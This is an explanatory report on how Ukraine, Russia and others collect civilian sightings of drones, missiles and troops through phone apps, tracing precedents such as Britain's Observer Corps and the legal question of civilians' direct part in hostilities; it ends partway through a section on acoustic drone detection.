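# Civilians as Sensors in Wartime Targeting and the Effects of Automated Data Fusion

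## What does it mean to use civilians as sensors?

On 22 October 2022, several people in southern Ukraine saw a Russian Kalibr cruise missile flying too low for radar to detect. They pointed their phones at it and pressed a red button in an app called ePPO. Air-defence crews received their reports within seconds and shot the missile down with a shoulder-fired Igla. This account comes from Hennadiy Suldin, one of the app's developers, in *Ingenious mobile app helps down first Russian missile in Ukraine*, published by Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency.

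Using civilians as sensors means adding what they see, hear or record to the information armed forces act on. The most common form is the civilian report, a sighting of enemy forces or weapons that a civilian sends to a state or an armed group, usually by phone. Armies have long questioned villagers and paid informers. Standing channels open to almost anyone are newer, and they allow a sighting to appear on a military map without anyone speaking to the person who reported it.

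States want such reports mainly because their own instruments have gaps. Radar needs a line of sight, so hills, woods and buildings can hide a drone or missile that flies low. *Citizen Sensors* (2026), an essay in *Small Wars Journal*, adds that a crowd of observers is hard to disable with a single strike and keeps working when a mass attack has saturated other defences. Human observers are well suited to detecting the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. It is small and flies low, which makes it hard for radar to detect, but it is also slow, and people on the ground recognise its distinctive engine noise.

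### Four kinds of civilian sensing

Civilians become sensors in four ways, which differ in what the person does and what the person knows.

Some people report what they see deliberately so that the military can attack it. In Ukraine, they use ePPO to report aircraft, missiles and drones, and the chatbot eVorog to report troops and equipment on the ground. When ePPO appeared, the Ukrainian armed forces' communications department publicly invited every citizen to "join the anti-missile and anti-aircraft defense of our skies", in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post. A person who accepts that invitation knows that someone may fire because of the report, but may not know how the report affects their own legal position.

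Other people also report deliberately, but to help their neighbours take shelter. In Syria in 2017 and 2018, a system named Sentry combined app reports from volunteer observers with acoustic data and open-source media to identify warplanes in flight. It estimated where they would strike and gave the public five to ten minutes' warning through social media, television and radio, according to *Citizen Sensors*. Observers do the same thing for a warning system as for a targeting system, and one system can serve both purposes. ePPO warns its users about ten minutes before something flies over them, but it also sends tracking data to the military, so a person who taps the button mainly to warn the next village also gives gunners a target's position.

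Someone who only receives alerts through an app isn't a sensor in any useful sense. Zarembo, Knodt and Kachel (2024), in *Smartphone resilience*, sort Ukraine's wartime apps by the direction in which information flows. ePPO and eVorog send information from citizens to the state, while eTryvoha sends air-raid alerts from the state to citizens.

Some people supply data without knowing that a military will use it. *The Use of Private Mobile Phones at War* (Shklovski and Wulf, 2018) notes that early in the war in the Donbas, the eastern Ukrainian region where fighting began in 2014, users of the Russian social network VKontakte inadvertently confirmed the presence of Russian forces in posts meant for friends. The study also describes both sides locating phones by their signals in order to aim artillery and rockets. This is a less clear example of using civilians as sensors, because the phones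 belonged mostly to soldiers and were being detected more than they were detecting anything else. There is less evidence that armies have systematically drawn targeting data from unaware civilians than there is for deliberate reporting.

Finally, a phone can detect a drone without anyone doing anything at that moment. In June 2026, the Lithuanian start-up Mainline launched a network of such phones called Drone Radar. Lithuania is not at war, but drones have crossed into its airspace. According to LRT's *Lithuanian startup launches open-source network to detect Shahed-type drones* (2026), a verified volunteer plugs in an unused Android phone near a window, and an app listens continuously for the low-frequency sound of a Shahed-type engine. If several nearby phones record the same signal, the system can estimate where the drone is. At least in the later iPhone version, the phone analyses the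 sound itself and sends a short clip and its location only after a possible match.

Lrytas' *Naktinio drono signalą užfiksavo ir pilietinis „Drone Radar“ tinklas* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had joined the Drone Radar network by mid-September, against a goal of 10,000. The network drew publicity that month for detecting a drone that was later destroyed over Lithuania, but the detection came from a sensor on a communications tower, not a phone. Residents' phones did detect a drone on the night of 11 November, according to 15min's *Lietuvos gyventojų telefonai aptiko drono signalus*.

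Unlike the VKontakte users, the volunteers in Lithuania know what they have joined. But their only decision is to install the app, and they may be asleep when their phone detects a sound. Such a detection may not count as a civilian report, since no civilian has seen anything or chosen to send it. Using a consumer phone does not make a sensor civilian either. Ukraine's Skyfortress network also relies on Android phones that listen around the clock, as Janes (2023) described, but these are military sensors, each housed in a purpose-made box about 30 centimetres square and connected to the national air-defence command network.

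### Observers before the smartphone

The best-known precedent is Britain's Observer Corps, which tracked aircraft inland at the start of the Second World War. British radar could detect aircraft at medium and high level over the sea but could not follow them once they crossed the coast. Observers then took over the tracking and reported the size and height of formations. *Air Defence of Great Britain*, an RAF Museum note on the corps's 1938 instructions, lists about 1,000 posts and 30,000 observers, most of them volunteers. Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command during the Battle of Britain, wrote in his despatch that the corps had been "the whole means of tracking enemy raids once they had crossed the coastline". He added that without it, fighters would rarely have intercepted anything inland. The Royal Observer Corps Association's *Chronological history of the ROYAL OBSERVER CORPS* reproduces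 the passage. Although the association represents former members and has an interest in quoting such praise, Dowding was the commander who depended on the reports, and the radar's limits support his account.

The corps was much more formal than an app. According to English Heritage, the government mobilised the observers in August 1939 and moved control of the corps from the police to the Air Ministry, and observers staffed the posts continuously until May 1945. A wartime recruiting poster promised women the chance to "do a front line job and live at home", which also roughly describes what ePPO offers.

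The United States ran ground observer organisations in the Second World War and again in the early Cold War, when it feared that Soviet bombers would fly in under its radar. A newspaper appeal for more volunteers in January 1955 put their number at 300,000. Canada had set up a similar corps in 1950, whose members reported by radio any aircraft with four or more engines. During a mock bomber attack on North America in 1955, the Canadian observers' reports came three hours ahead of the radar's. Observers became less useful as radar coverage and computerised control improved, and both countries disbanded them by the end of the decade. Cheap low-flying drones have since reopened gaps in radar coverage that civilian observers can help fill.

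Mobile phones became sensors in the Donbas war. Shklovski and Wulf interviewed soldiers, volunteers, refugees and residents on the Russian side of the border in 2015 and in Kyiv and Mariupol in 2017. They found that mobile reception stayed more or less normal while the two sides shelled each other. Ukrainian personnel told them freely that both sides located phones by triangulation, working out a position from the signals a phone exchanges with several cell towers. The researchers could not find solid technical documentation of how the armies did this, so the account rests on interviews.

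A Ukrainian military order from that period advised soldiers to make their calls from places with many civilians, preferably in recently liberated towns. It also advised them to refuse phone credit from locals, because a young woman offering it might work for the enemy. The order thus treated civilians both as cover for the soldiers' signals and as possible enemy agents. However, the study describes no organised scheme for civilians to report enemy positions. That came after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

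### What phones added

Observers in 1940 reported from posts at known points on the map, which gave their exact location. A smartphone determines its own location, so anybody can report from anywhere, and its compass gives the direction in which the user is pointing it. The phone also records the time automatically, and its camera and microphone can add a picture or a sound that somebody else can check. Because the phone captures the location, a frightened person doesn't have to describe it in words, which is slow and invites mistakes.

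Speed is the change that people mention most. *Crowdsourced War* (Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera, 2025) reports that information appears at air-defence stations two to seven seconds after a user taps the ePPO app. *Close than 200,000 people have already installed the “ePPO” app* (Media Center Ukraine, 2022) reports that Suldin, the app's developer, told a briefing in Odesa that crews had four to five minutes to prepare and calculate the Kalibr missile's route. Both figures can be true, because the seconds measure how fast the data moved and the minutes measure how much notice the crews had before they needed to fire.

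ePPO has far more participants than the older schemes had, but it relies on people who happen to be looking up. *Citizen Sensors* reports that the app had more than 850,000 verified users in 2026 and had received more than 4 million reports by December 2025. That is roughly five reports per verified user in a little over three years, and some users have presumably never sent one. The Observer Corps had 30,000 observers, but they were trained and worked on a rota to watch the sky continuously.

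Hathaway and colleagues treat reporting apps as one part of a wider phenomenon they name "crowdsourced war", which also takes in volunteer hacking and online fundraising for weapons. Their definition has six features:

1. A party to an armed conflict makes an appeal.
2. It directs the appeal to civilians.
3. It asks them to support or assist a task or project connected with the conflict.
4. Each civilian usually contributes only a little to the overall effort.
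5. Technology makes it possible to contribute and coordinate at a distance.
6. The contributors have little direct contact with one another.

ePPO and eVorog meet all six. The Observer Corps arguably fails the last, since its members served together in local posts. The VKontakte users fall outside because nobody had appealed to them, and Drone Radar falls outside for now because a private company in a country at peace runs it. So crowdsourced war and civilian sensing overlap without coinciding. The definition is most useful for picking out the cases in which a warring party has *asked*, which matters later for what that party owes the people who answer.

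### From a sighting to a strike

Soldiers often call the steps in attacking a target the kill chain. First, a person or device detects an object. Operators or software then locate it, track it if it is moving, and identify it, which includes making sure that it is not one of their own. A commander or gunner with the authority to attack decides whether to do so and with what weapon. After the weapon fires, someone checks the result. A civilian report normally enters at detection and helps with location and tracking. It may also help with identification, since ePPO asks the user to select the type of target. Someone else decides whether to fire, and may never learn which civilians supplied the information.

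Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the journalist David Kirichenko reduces the targeting sequence to detecting a target, relaying the information and destroying the target. He argues that good software shortens the time between detection and destruction. His main example is Delta, the Ukrainian military's battle management system, a shared digital map with information from many sources. He compares it to the British operations rooms of 1940, where staff combined information from radar, observers and gun batteries so that commanders could see the whole battle at once.

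The work in those rooms was data fusion, which means merging information from several sources into one estimate of what is where. Suppose one person points a phone at a noise in the dark, which gives a direction but no distance. If a second person a few kilometres away gives another direction, the object should be near the place where the two lines cross. Combining reports can also give a speed that no single report contains. Suppose people in two villages nine kilometres apart each mark something directly overhead, three minutes apart. If it is the same object, it is travelling at 180 kilometres an hour, which is about right for a propeller-driven drone. If the gap were forty seconds, the speed would be 810 kilometres an hour, and the object would more likely be a cruise missile.

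That arithmetic works only if the reports describe the same object, so someone first has to decide which reports belong together. Reports of two drones passing a minute apart can look like one fast missile, and ten people reporting the same drone can make it look like ten drones. In wartime Britain, people matched reports by hand. The RAF Museum's *Defence of Great Britain against air attack*, a note on the plotters' handbook, explains that observer centres plotted reports from numerous posts and compiled them into an air picture. When software merges the reports, this is called automated fusion. ePPO's system aggregates reports as they arrive to estimate direction and speed, and the resulting marks supplement what the radar shows.

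### The rule of distinction

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how wars are fought, and its chief texts are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. One of its basic rules, the principle of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians apart from combatants and to attack only combatants and other military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states, contains this rule, and the protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine. Under the protocol, a civilian is, roughly, anyone who does not belong to a party's armed forces, and an attacker in doubt about a person's status must treat that person as a civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

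## How do Ukraine's reporting apps and chatbots work?

Ukraine's two main reporting systems, eVorog and ePPO, differ in what users do and who acts on their reports. Both factors help determine whether a user is taking a direct part in hostilities. eVorog collects descriptions and pictures of troops on the ground, mostly from people living near the front or under Russian occupation, and staff have to interpret them. ePPO collects a location and a compass direction from people who see or hear something in the sky, and software plots these on air-defence maps within seconds. The Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic intelligence agency, also runs a chatbot, and there is a smaller app named Bachu.

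### Logging in through Diia

Diia is the government app that Ukrainians use to file tax returns, renew passports and apply for benefits. According to Hathaway and colleagues, it was on 19 million smartphones in 2023, about 70 percent of those in the country. Its designers built it to confirm which Ukrainian citizen is using it, so when the full-scale invasion began in 2022, the government already had a way to check the identity of people who wanted to send it military information.

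Diia checks the identity of people who use eVorog and ePPO, but the reporting happens elsewhere, although Hathaway and colleagues describe both tools as residing on the Diia platform. An eVorog user can start from Diia's home screen but chats with the bot on the messaging service Telegram. ePPO is a separate app that requires registration through Diia. The ministry that runs eVorog urges people to open it only from Diia or one official link, according to UNN's *Ukrainians sent 628+ thousand messages via eVorog chatbot*. The ministry is presumably worried about imitations, since a fake chatbot could collect the names of people willing to report.

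It is less clear what the state keeps about the person who reports. Hathaway and colleagues write that eVorog stores the user's verified identity in a central database. In a March 2025 interview reported in TVP World's *Ukraine's 'eEnemy' chatbot vital for gathering intel on Russian troops*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, called the information "depersonalized". They could both be right if the system stores names in one place and forwards sightings without them, but neither source explains this. A stored list of names could endanger people in occupied towns if Russia stole it. According to *Citizen Sensors*, Diia verifies ePPO users, but their reports include only the location and the object observed.

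Fedorov argues that the login keeps Russians from submitting fake reports. It may not always do so, and verified citizens can also be mistaken or lie.

### eVorog: from a photograph to a military unit

The Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the eVorog chatbot in March 2022, about two weeks after the invasion began. After logging in, the user sends photos or video and answers questions about what happened. Reports can cover subjects such as Russian equipment in civilian areas, violence against civilians, property damage and looting, and the user can add details that might identify the soldiers involved. The chatbot automatically records the coordinates and sends everything to the government. The user then receives a message saying that each "shot" in the bot means one less enemy.

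eVorog gathers evidence of crimes as well as targets. The government's reporting tools feed a central database at the Prosecutor General's Office, which sorts and preserves the material for possible trials. Users can send a picture of a looted shop or a tank through the same chatbot, and the published totals do not separate evidence of crimes from reports of targets.

In one early case, Russian armoured vehicles with missile launchers drove into a neighbourhood in southern Ukraine, and staff at the digital ministry's headquarters in Kyiv followed dozens of messages from residents. Fedorov said that residents of almost every apartment on two streets sent one, which allowed the ministry to work out where the vehicles were. Hathaway and colleagues, who retell the episode, do not identify who then decides whether a sighting is good enough to pass to a military unit. Fedorov was more explicit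 about tips on suspected collaborators. People sent more than 2,000 of these in July 2022 alone, and he said that each was thoroughly verified before it reached the Security Service, according to Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*. Tank sightings may not be checked as thoroughly, because a tank can move within hours and leave less time for verification.

The ministry also asks users for specific information. In April 2024 it asked residents of occupied Crimea for the locations of Bastion coastal missile systems, their refuelling stations and the personnel who maintain them. Fedorov described another request in a report by the news site Censor.NET, *eVorog bot has already been used by 628 thousand Ukrainians*. He said that a user in the Zaporizhzhia region answered a request for information about a Russian electronic-warfare device, and that the device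 was gone the next day. Someone who searches for an item on the military's list is doing more than someone who photographs a column passing the window, even though both use the same chatbot.

Most reports come from the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions and from Crimea, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army*. They most often concern personnel, strongpoints, tanks, drones and armoured fighting vehicles. Russia occupies much of that territory, so someone who sends a report may have to hand their phone to a Russian soldier at a checkpoint later that day.

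Fedorov advises people to send a report only if they are sure that nothing threatens their life, and afterwards to delete the footage, the chatbot conversation, the contents of the Deleted folder and the messenger's cache. He also advises against discussing Russian equipment over the phone. Phones usually keep erased pictures in the Deleted folder for a while, so a soldier may still find a photo that was deleted only once. The advice helps against someone who searches the phone by hand, but less against someone who watches the network or has software that recovers erased files.

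### ePPO: one button

ePPO began outside the government. The Technari design group, whose founders include Hennadiy Suldin and Andriy Kosyak, started work on it in May 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian crowdsourcing app helps destroy first Russian missile* (2022). They had low-flying subsonic cruise missiles in mind, above all the Kalibr. The Android version came out in October 2022 and an iPhone version followed.

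To report an object in ePPO, the user picks its type from a menu that includes helicopter, drone, missile and explosion, points the phone towards it, and presses a large red button. The phone adds its own position and compass heading. Because the user doesn't type anything or take a photograph, reporting is much faster than in eVorog, but a single report contains almost nothing that anyone could check.

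The report then appears as a mark on the maps of air-defence stations throughout Ukraine, after a delay of two to seven seconds according to one of the developers. If that is right, nobody can examine each report closely before it appears, so software or the crew looking at the map must do any weighing of reports.

ePPO also forecasts. At a briefing in August 2023, reported in Media Center Ukraine's *The ePPO app (electronic air defense forces app) will now notify users* (2023), Suldin said that artificial intelligence builds a probable route from the reports and tells air-defence crews where the target will be in ten minutes. Until then only the military had received these warnings. Now ordinary users would get them too, first on Android and a week later on iPhones. Suldin's reason was that many people ignored the general air-raid alarm and were then hurt by broken glass or by fragments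 of missiles and drones that had been shot down. He hoped that a warning about their own street would get them away from the windows.

*Citizen Sensors* reports that users are warned ten minutes before overflight. Suldin, however, gave ten minutes as the figure for air-defence crews' forecasts, and said users learn that something will be near them "in a few minutes". Ten minutes' warning is probably realistic for slow drones but optimistic for missiles. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes, so the software needs a decent track only from that distance. A cruise missile at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 130 kilometres in the same time, often over country where few people have the app.

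The forecast depends on how many people press the button and where they are. Suldin said the system received 530 alerts during the last mass missile attack before the briefing, when it had 343,000 users. He wanted 620 to 640 alerts and thought this would take 390,000 to 402,000 users, which assumes that alerts rise roughly in proportion to users. He most wanted to recruit people in the countryside. Gunners had told him that one signal from a village was worth ten from the city. He gave no reason, but a missile usually crosses villages before it reaches a city, and villages have fewer people to notice it.

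### The first reported interception

On the morning of 22 October 2022, Russia attacked infrastructure across Ukraine with 17 air-launched cruise missiles and 16 Kalibrs fired from ships in the Black Sea. Ukrainian air defences shot down 18 missiles, according to Air Force figures reported in *Russia's missile strike* (Romanenko, 2022). Suldin dates ePPO's first confirmed use in combat to the same day, when it helped down a low-flying Kalibr in the southern operational zone.

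Media Center Ukraine reports him as saying that none of the people who marked the missile made a mistake. He describes four to five minutes' notice, which at 800 kilometres an hour puts the Kalibr about 55 to 65 kilometres away when the crews learned of it. The shoulder-fired Igla has a much shorter range, so the warning could not have let them fire earlier. But the crews could learn from it which part of the sky to watch, which matters a lot when the target is in range only briefly.

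Several outlets reported the story, including Ukrinform, Euromaidan Press and Andreikovets, in *The developer of the "ePPO" informed about the first missile shot down*, but all of them were repeating Suldin, who had helped build the app and wanted more people to install it. The Air Force's figures make his account plausible, because Kalibrs were in the air that day and Ukrainian crews were hitting missiles, but they don't show that this crew would have missed without the app.

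### The Security Service's bot and Bachu

The Security Service (SSU) opened a Telegram bot named stop_russian_war_bot at the start of the full-scale invasion. Ilya Vitiuk, who then headed the service's cyber department, said in an interview summarised by the SSU that the bot had received more than 100,000 messages about enemy movements. He described how the service handled them in more detail than Fedorov has for eVorog. He said officers clarified and checked the reports using the service's own intelligence and drone operators, compared them with satellite data, and sent the results to artillery units. Vitiuk credited the process with several hundred hits on Russian convoys, a claim that rests on his word.

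In this system a civilian report prompts a search, and the artillery acts on what the search finds. The civilian therefore contributes less directly than in ePPO, where the user's mark itself goes to the gunners. The bot also takes information about collaborators, looting and war crimes, which goes to investigators. The SSU says users stay anonymous, whereas eVorog requires a verified login. The SSU evidently relies more on checking the sighting than on knowing who sent it. In December 2024 it launched a second bot, which has little to do with targeting because it collects reports of Russian attempts to recruit Ukrainians for arson and similar attacks.

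Bachu, whose name means "I see", does much the same job as eVorog but works without an internet connection. Hathaway and colleagues mention it only briefly and do not explain how it sends reports offline. The obvious design would store each report on the phone until a connection returns. That would help where the network has failed, but the sighting would be older when it arrived, and the evidence would stay on the phone longer.

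### How many people report, and how often

Ukrainian officials have published running totals for eVorog since its first weeks, but some totals count people and others count reports. The spring 2022 figure from the Patrol Police, given in Ukrinform's *More than 200,000 Ukrainians join chatbot to spot enemy forces*, counted people. The ministry's figure in August counted reports. In autumn 2024, Censor.NET wrote that 628,000 Ukrainians had used the bot, while UNN wrote that Ukrainians had sent more than 628,000 reports. The June 2025 figure of 674,000, from Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*, again counted people.

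These figures are almost certainly all counts of reports rather than people. The ministry statement that UNN quotes says that Ukrainians had used the chatbot more than 628,000 *times*. One user had sent 347 reports, so there must be fewer users than reports, and a ministry keen to advertise the service is unlikely to have published the smaller number as its total for reports. The number of people who took part is unknown.

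The averages below use 10 March 2022 as the launch date and the middle of the month as the date of each total, except the one UNN published on 1 November 2024. The spring 2022 total has no exact date, so the first two rows give a range based on possible dates from mid-April to the end of May.

| Date | eVorog total | Described as | Average per day since previous total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
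| Spring 2022 | over 200,000 | people | 2,400 to 5,600 | Ukrinform |
| August 2022 | 344,000 | reports | 1,200 to 1,900 | Ukrinform |
| November 2024 | 628,000 | people and reports | about 350 | UNN |
| March 2025 | 663,000 | reports | about 260 | Ukrinform |
| June 2025 | 674,000 | people | about 120 | Ukrinform |

The decline is too large to be explained by uncertain dates. eVorog received about 2,200 reports a day from its launch to August 2022, and about 120 a day in the spring of 2025. Fedorov conceded in March 2025 that activity was much lower than in the first year, and added that the Russians were trying to fight it. The war had also changed. In March 2022, Russian columns were driving through populated districts around Kyiv and other northern cities, past people Russia did not yet control. Three years later, most of the people likely to send reports lived under an established occupation.

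Coverage of the same interview gives two incompatible rates. TVP World's opening line says hundreds of messages arrive daily, but it quotes Fedorov as saying "hundreds of reports every week". Rubryka's *'YeVoroh' chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* also attributes the weekly rate to him. The totals for March to June 2025 average roughly 840 a week, which supports "hundreds weekly" for that spring. The previous winter averaged about 1,800 a week, so "hundreds daily" would have been fair then, though nobody quotes Fedorov as saying it.

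Most of the published figures for ePPO are user counts. Media Center Ukraine reported that in autumn 2022 about 180,000 people had downloaded the app and 160,000 of them had verified themselves. The English text could also mean 180,000 unverified downloads in addition to the 160,000, but that total of 340,000 would exceed the 330,000 downloads the developers announced in March 2023. Growth then nearly stopped for a few months, and ePPO had 343,000 users in August 2023. By 2026, it had more than 850,000 verified users.

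ePPO had received 4 million reports by December 2025, an average of about 3,400 a day since its launch. Suldin's figure of 530 alerts for an entire mass attack in 2023 is hard to reconcile with that average. Perhaps reporting grew steeply as Russia sent more drones, or perhaps each of his "alerts" combined several people's reports. Without an intermediate total, it is impossible to say whether ePPO's use rose steadily or jumped. It clearly did not fade as eVorog's did, probably because most people who report a drone are in territory that Ukraine controls, and pressing the button may bring them a warning in return.

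### The public drone maps of autumn 2026

For most of the war, civilians could send the military sightings of drones but could not see the picture the military built. This became a political issue in September 2026, when the prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, announced plans for a state app, based on Diia, that would show the movement of drones and missiles, according to bigmir)net's *Уряд анонсував застосунок про рух шахедів і ракет* (2026). Later that month the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who publishes as "Flash", called for the map of Shahed movements to be opened to everyone. He said that petrol stations, the state railway and some Telegram channels already had access, according to Позняковська's *Це збереже сотні життів* (2026).

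The map that went live on 17 October was part of Povitriana Tryvoha ("Air Alert"), an app that Ajax Systems and Stfalcon had built in 2022. In РБК-Україна's *"Віраж-планшет". Ігнат пояснив, чому додаток "Повітряна тривога" не показує балістику*, Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that the data come directly from military systems, including Virazh-Planshet, which crews use to follow targets in the air. The public sees marks for Shaheds, guided glide bombs and cruise missiles, each with its region, speed and direction. Ihnat said that the civilian version might be somewhat inaccurate to avoid giving Russia useful information, and that specialists had argued for a long time about how to present it. He did not mention ePPO. Civilian reports may still influence the map through the military systems, but users cannot tell whether a mark came from radar or a civilian report.

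The map does not show ballistic missiles, because they fly too fast for it to keep up. The Air Force announces them on its Telegram, WhatsApp and Viber channels instead. Stfalcon's web version leaves out anything faster than 2,000 kilometres an hour. An object at that speed covers 11 kilometres in twenty seconds, compared with one kilometre for a Shahed.

On the evening of 1 November, two weeks after its launch, the app sent users false warnings of chemical and radiation hazards and of street fighting in Kyiv. At midday the Air Force had recommended it to people following a mass drone attack, as РБК-Україна's *Відстежити рух дронів можна самостійно, але не балістики* reported. The developers said that hackers had reached an operator's workstation but not the software on people's phones, according to 24 Канал's *Застосунок "Повітряна тривога": відновлено роботу*. Alerts began to return overnight,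 but the moving targets did not return until 13 November, and then only for people who logged in through Diia. The Air Force had demanded this condition so that Russia could not use the data, as KP.UA's *Застосунок "Повітряна тривога" після зламу знову показує рух цілей* reported. Diia confirms that the user is verified and passes on no personal data. Users now need Diia to see drones as well as to report them, although a verified user can still send someone a screenshot.

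Volunteers and private companies also run their own maps. InternetUA's *4 карти повітряних тривог, де видно шахеди і ракети* (2026) compared several of them in October. Monitor, a volunteer project with a popular Telegram channel, focuses on drones, needs no registration and updates about every twenty seconds. The positions it shows are approximate and late, and some drones never appear. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Is a Russian drone near you right now?* that Monitor's makers therefore warn users that an empty screen doesn't prove they are safe.

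The city guide Visit Kyiv shows ballistic missiles on its map, but it has no sensors. It gathers posts from the Air Force and from volunteer channels on Telegram, and adds a mark when several channels mention the same target. If those channels are copying one another, several mentions may come from a single observation. The map counts down the seconds to arrival using the target's average speed and last known course, and does not account for air defence. A drone that has changed course or been shot down can therefore still appear to approach the city until somebody posts a correction.

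## Who else collects civilian reports in wartime?

Russia has an app that does much the same thing as Ukraine's, and systems elsewhere have had other aims. In Syria, volunteers reported warplanes so that people could reach shelter. An American company paid people in dozens of countries to collect data, and offered its services to US special forces in Afghanistan. In Lithuania, residents lend their old phones to a listening network.

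### Russia: Radar

On 10 June 2026, the governor of the Omsk region declared the region's first drone alert, and sirens sounded across Omsk, a city in western Siberia more than 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The same day, the local news site SuperOmsk told residents that they could report suspicious drones through a phone app named Radar (*Омичи могут сообщить о подозрительных БПЛА через приложение*, 2026). The All-Russia People's Front, a political movement that Vladimir Putin founded in 2011, developed the app.

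Users of the Radar app can report drones, missiles, explosions, unidentified suspicious objects and the activity of sabotage and reconnaissance groups. Radar therefore covers the aerial targets that Ukrainians report through ePPO and some of the ground targets they report through eVorog. The People's Front says that it passes every message to the responsible state officials at once, and that with the public's help the enemy's weapons will be destroyed in time. It should therefore be clear to users that their reports are meant to lead to attacks. But the movement does not say which officials receive the reports, so a sighting might reach an air-defence crew within seconds or wait for a duty officer to make a phone call.

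According to the developers, users without an internet connection can send the report by text message. This could matter a good deal in Omsk, where SuperOmsk ran a feature that week on the city's year without mobile internet.

The People's Front also warns users that they may face prosecution under Article 306 of the Russian Criminal Code if they knowingly submit false information. That article punishes knowingly false reports of a crime, so it applies more clearly to an invented sabotage group than to an invented drone, and it does not cover honest mistakes. Enforcing it requires tracing the sender, which is probably not hard because Russians must show identity documents to buy a SIM card. It is unclear whether the warning improves the reports, since it may deter both pranksters and people who heard an engine at night but aren't sure it was a drone.

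The People's Front calls Radar the only app of its kind in Russia. It gives no figures for how many people use the app or what air defences have hit as a result, so Radar's scale and military value are unknown.

### Syria: Sentry

Two Americans who had worked with Syrian civilians developed Sentry, a warning system, in response to indiscriminate bombing by the Syrian and Russian air forces. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt describes the system in *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), a series from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Observers who saw a warplane entered its type, activity and direction. Software estimated its trajectory and sent warnings through Facebook, Telegram, Twitter and sirens. The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue organisation, learned when and where to expect the attack. If people lived in the area, the rescuers alerted medical facilities,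 which could prepare for the wounded.

Jets are as fast as cruise missiles, so Sentry needed a first sighting far from the threatened town to give five to ten minutes' warning. People who lived near air bases or under the usual flight paths were therefore especially useful. Microphones farther along the route could show that a plane was still on its predicted course at night or above cloud, when an observer on the ground would see nothing.

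Schmitt gives legal weight to the difference in purpose between Sentry and ePPO. He points out that fighters could also have used Sentry's warnings, for instance to alert air defences or to empty a building before a strike. Anyone with a social media account could read the warnings, so the developers could not have kept them from fighters without also keeping them from civilians. But the Syrian opposition had few weapons that could reach a fast jet, so the warnings were mainly useful for taking shelter.

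### Premise Data: contributors who may not know

Premise Data, an American company, pays users of its app for small tasks such as taking photographs, answering surveys or recording food prices. In 2019 it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, including Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen. Most of its clients have been businesses that want commercial information, but The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also working for the United States and other governments. Schmitt quotes the newspaper's findings at length.

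Some of this government work was innocuous, such as a study of why people hesitate to accept vaccines. A 2019 pitch to the American special operations task force in Afghanistan was different. Premise proposed three services that could respond to a commander's information requirements:

- measuring the effect of American information operations;
- scouting and mapping places important to social life, such as mosques, banks and internet cafes;
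- covertly monitoring mobile-phone towers and Wi-Fi signals over an area of 100 square kilometres.

The third service would have used contributors' phones themselves as sensors. A phone regularly picks up the names and signal strengths of nearby Wi-Fi networks. If enough phones record these names along with their own positions, someone can map the networks. Anyone with this map who learns which networks another phone can detect can estimate that phone's location, even if its GPS is off. The strength of signals from phone towers is also useful to a military that wants to jam communications.

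According to the Wall Street Journal, the tasks had to be designed to "safeguard true intent", so contributors would not necessarily know that they were taking part in a government operation. Someone might accept a few dollars to photograph a bank and assume the client was another bank. Unlike someone who installs ePPO, that person would have no chance to weigh the risk of being caught working for a foreign army.

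The pitch shows what Premise was willing to sell, but not that the task force bought all three services or that anyone used the data to choose a target. Most of what Premise's contributors supplied would not count as civilian reports either, since information such as food prices does not describe sightings of enemy forces. Still, the pitch is better evidence of organised collection from unaware civilians than the VKontakte posts from the Donbas, because it shows a plan to keep the purpose from the people collecting the data.

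### Lithuania: residents who noticed what radar missed

Residents of Lithuania were reporting drones before they had an app for it. On Sunday 17 May 2026, a military drone, apparently Ukrainian, turned up in a field near the village of Samanė in northern Lithuania. Military radar had not detected it, and the authorities learned of it from local people, LRT reported. Another drone exploded in a lake near the border with Belarus. The Lithuanian authorities knew of it only because someone in that thinly populated area heard the explosion, whereas Estonia and Latvia registered the drones that entered their own airspace a day later, according to Gerdžiūnas in *Drones stalk Baltic skies*.

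Both reports came after the drones were on the ground. Reports of drones still in the air are more useful but often much less reliable, because most people can't tell whether a dot in the night sky is a drone, a star or an airliner. Danish authorities received thousands of reports of drones over Copenhagen and other airports, but none was good enough to serve later as proof that a drone had been there. Lynes (2026), in *Kasserte telefoner og mobilmaster kan spore ulovlige droner*, recalls the episode to explain why several countries are looking for other ways to detect drones.

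In Mainline's Drone Radar, software makes the judgement instead of the resident. Despite its name, the network has no radar. It combines the phone app with a public map of detections. According to LRT, the company has 20 specialists, and its partners include the Lithuanian Artificial Intelligence Association and members of the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a voluntary paramilitary organisation.

### How a phone detects a drone

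The phone can also stand on a balcony or in an attic, as long as it picks up outdoor sound. Detection has five steps, which Mainline's chief executive, Audrius Zujus, described to Lynes:

1. The app continuously scans for sounds that resemble an engine.
2. When it finds one, software on the phone compares the sound with those of drones and small aircraft.
3. If the sound is similar enough, the phone sends a ten-second clip to Mainline's server.
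4. A second algorithm on the server analyses the clip.
5. A person listens to it, and if it sounds like a drone, the detection appears on the map.

Zujus's team built the phone software's filter by hand to look for particular patterns of change in frequency, because Zujus thought a neural network would produce too many false alarms. A Shahed's engine can sound like a lawnmower's, but the drone moves much faster, which changes the pitch a listener hears. Because of the Doppler effect, sound waves bunch up ahead of a moving engine and spread out behind it, so the pitch falls as the engine passes, as an ambulance siren's does.

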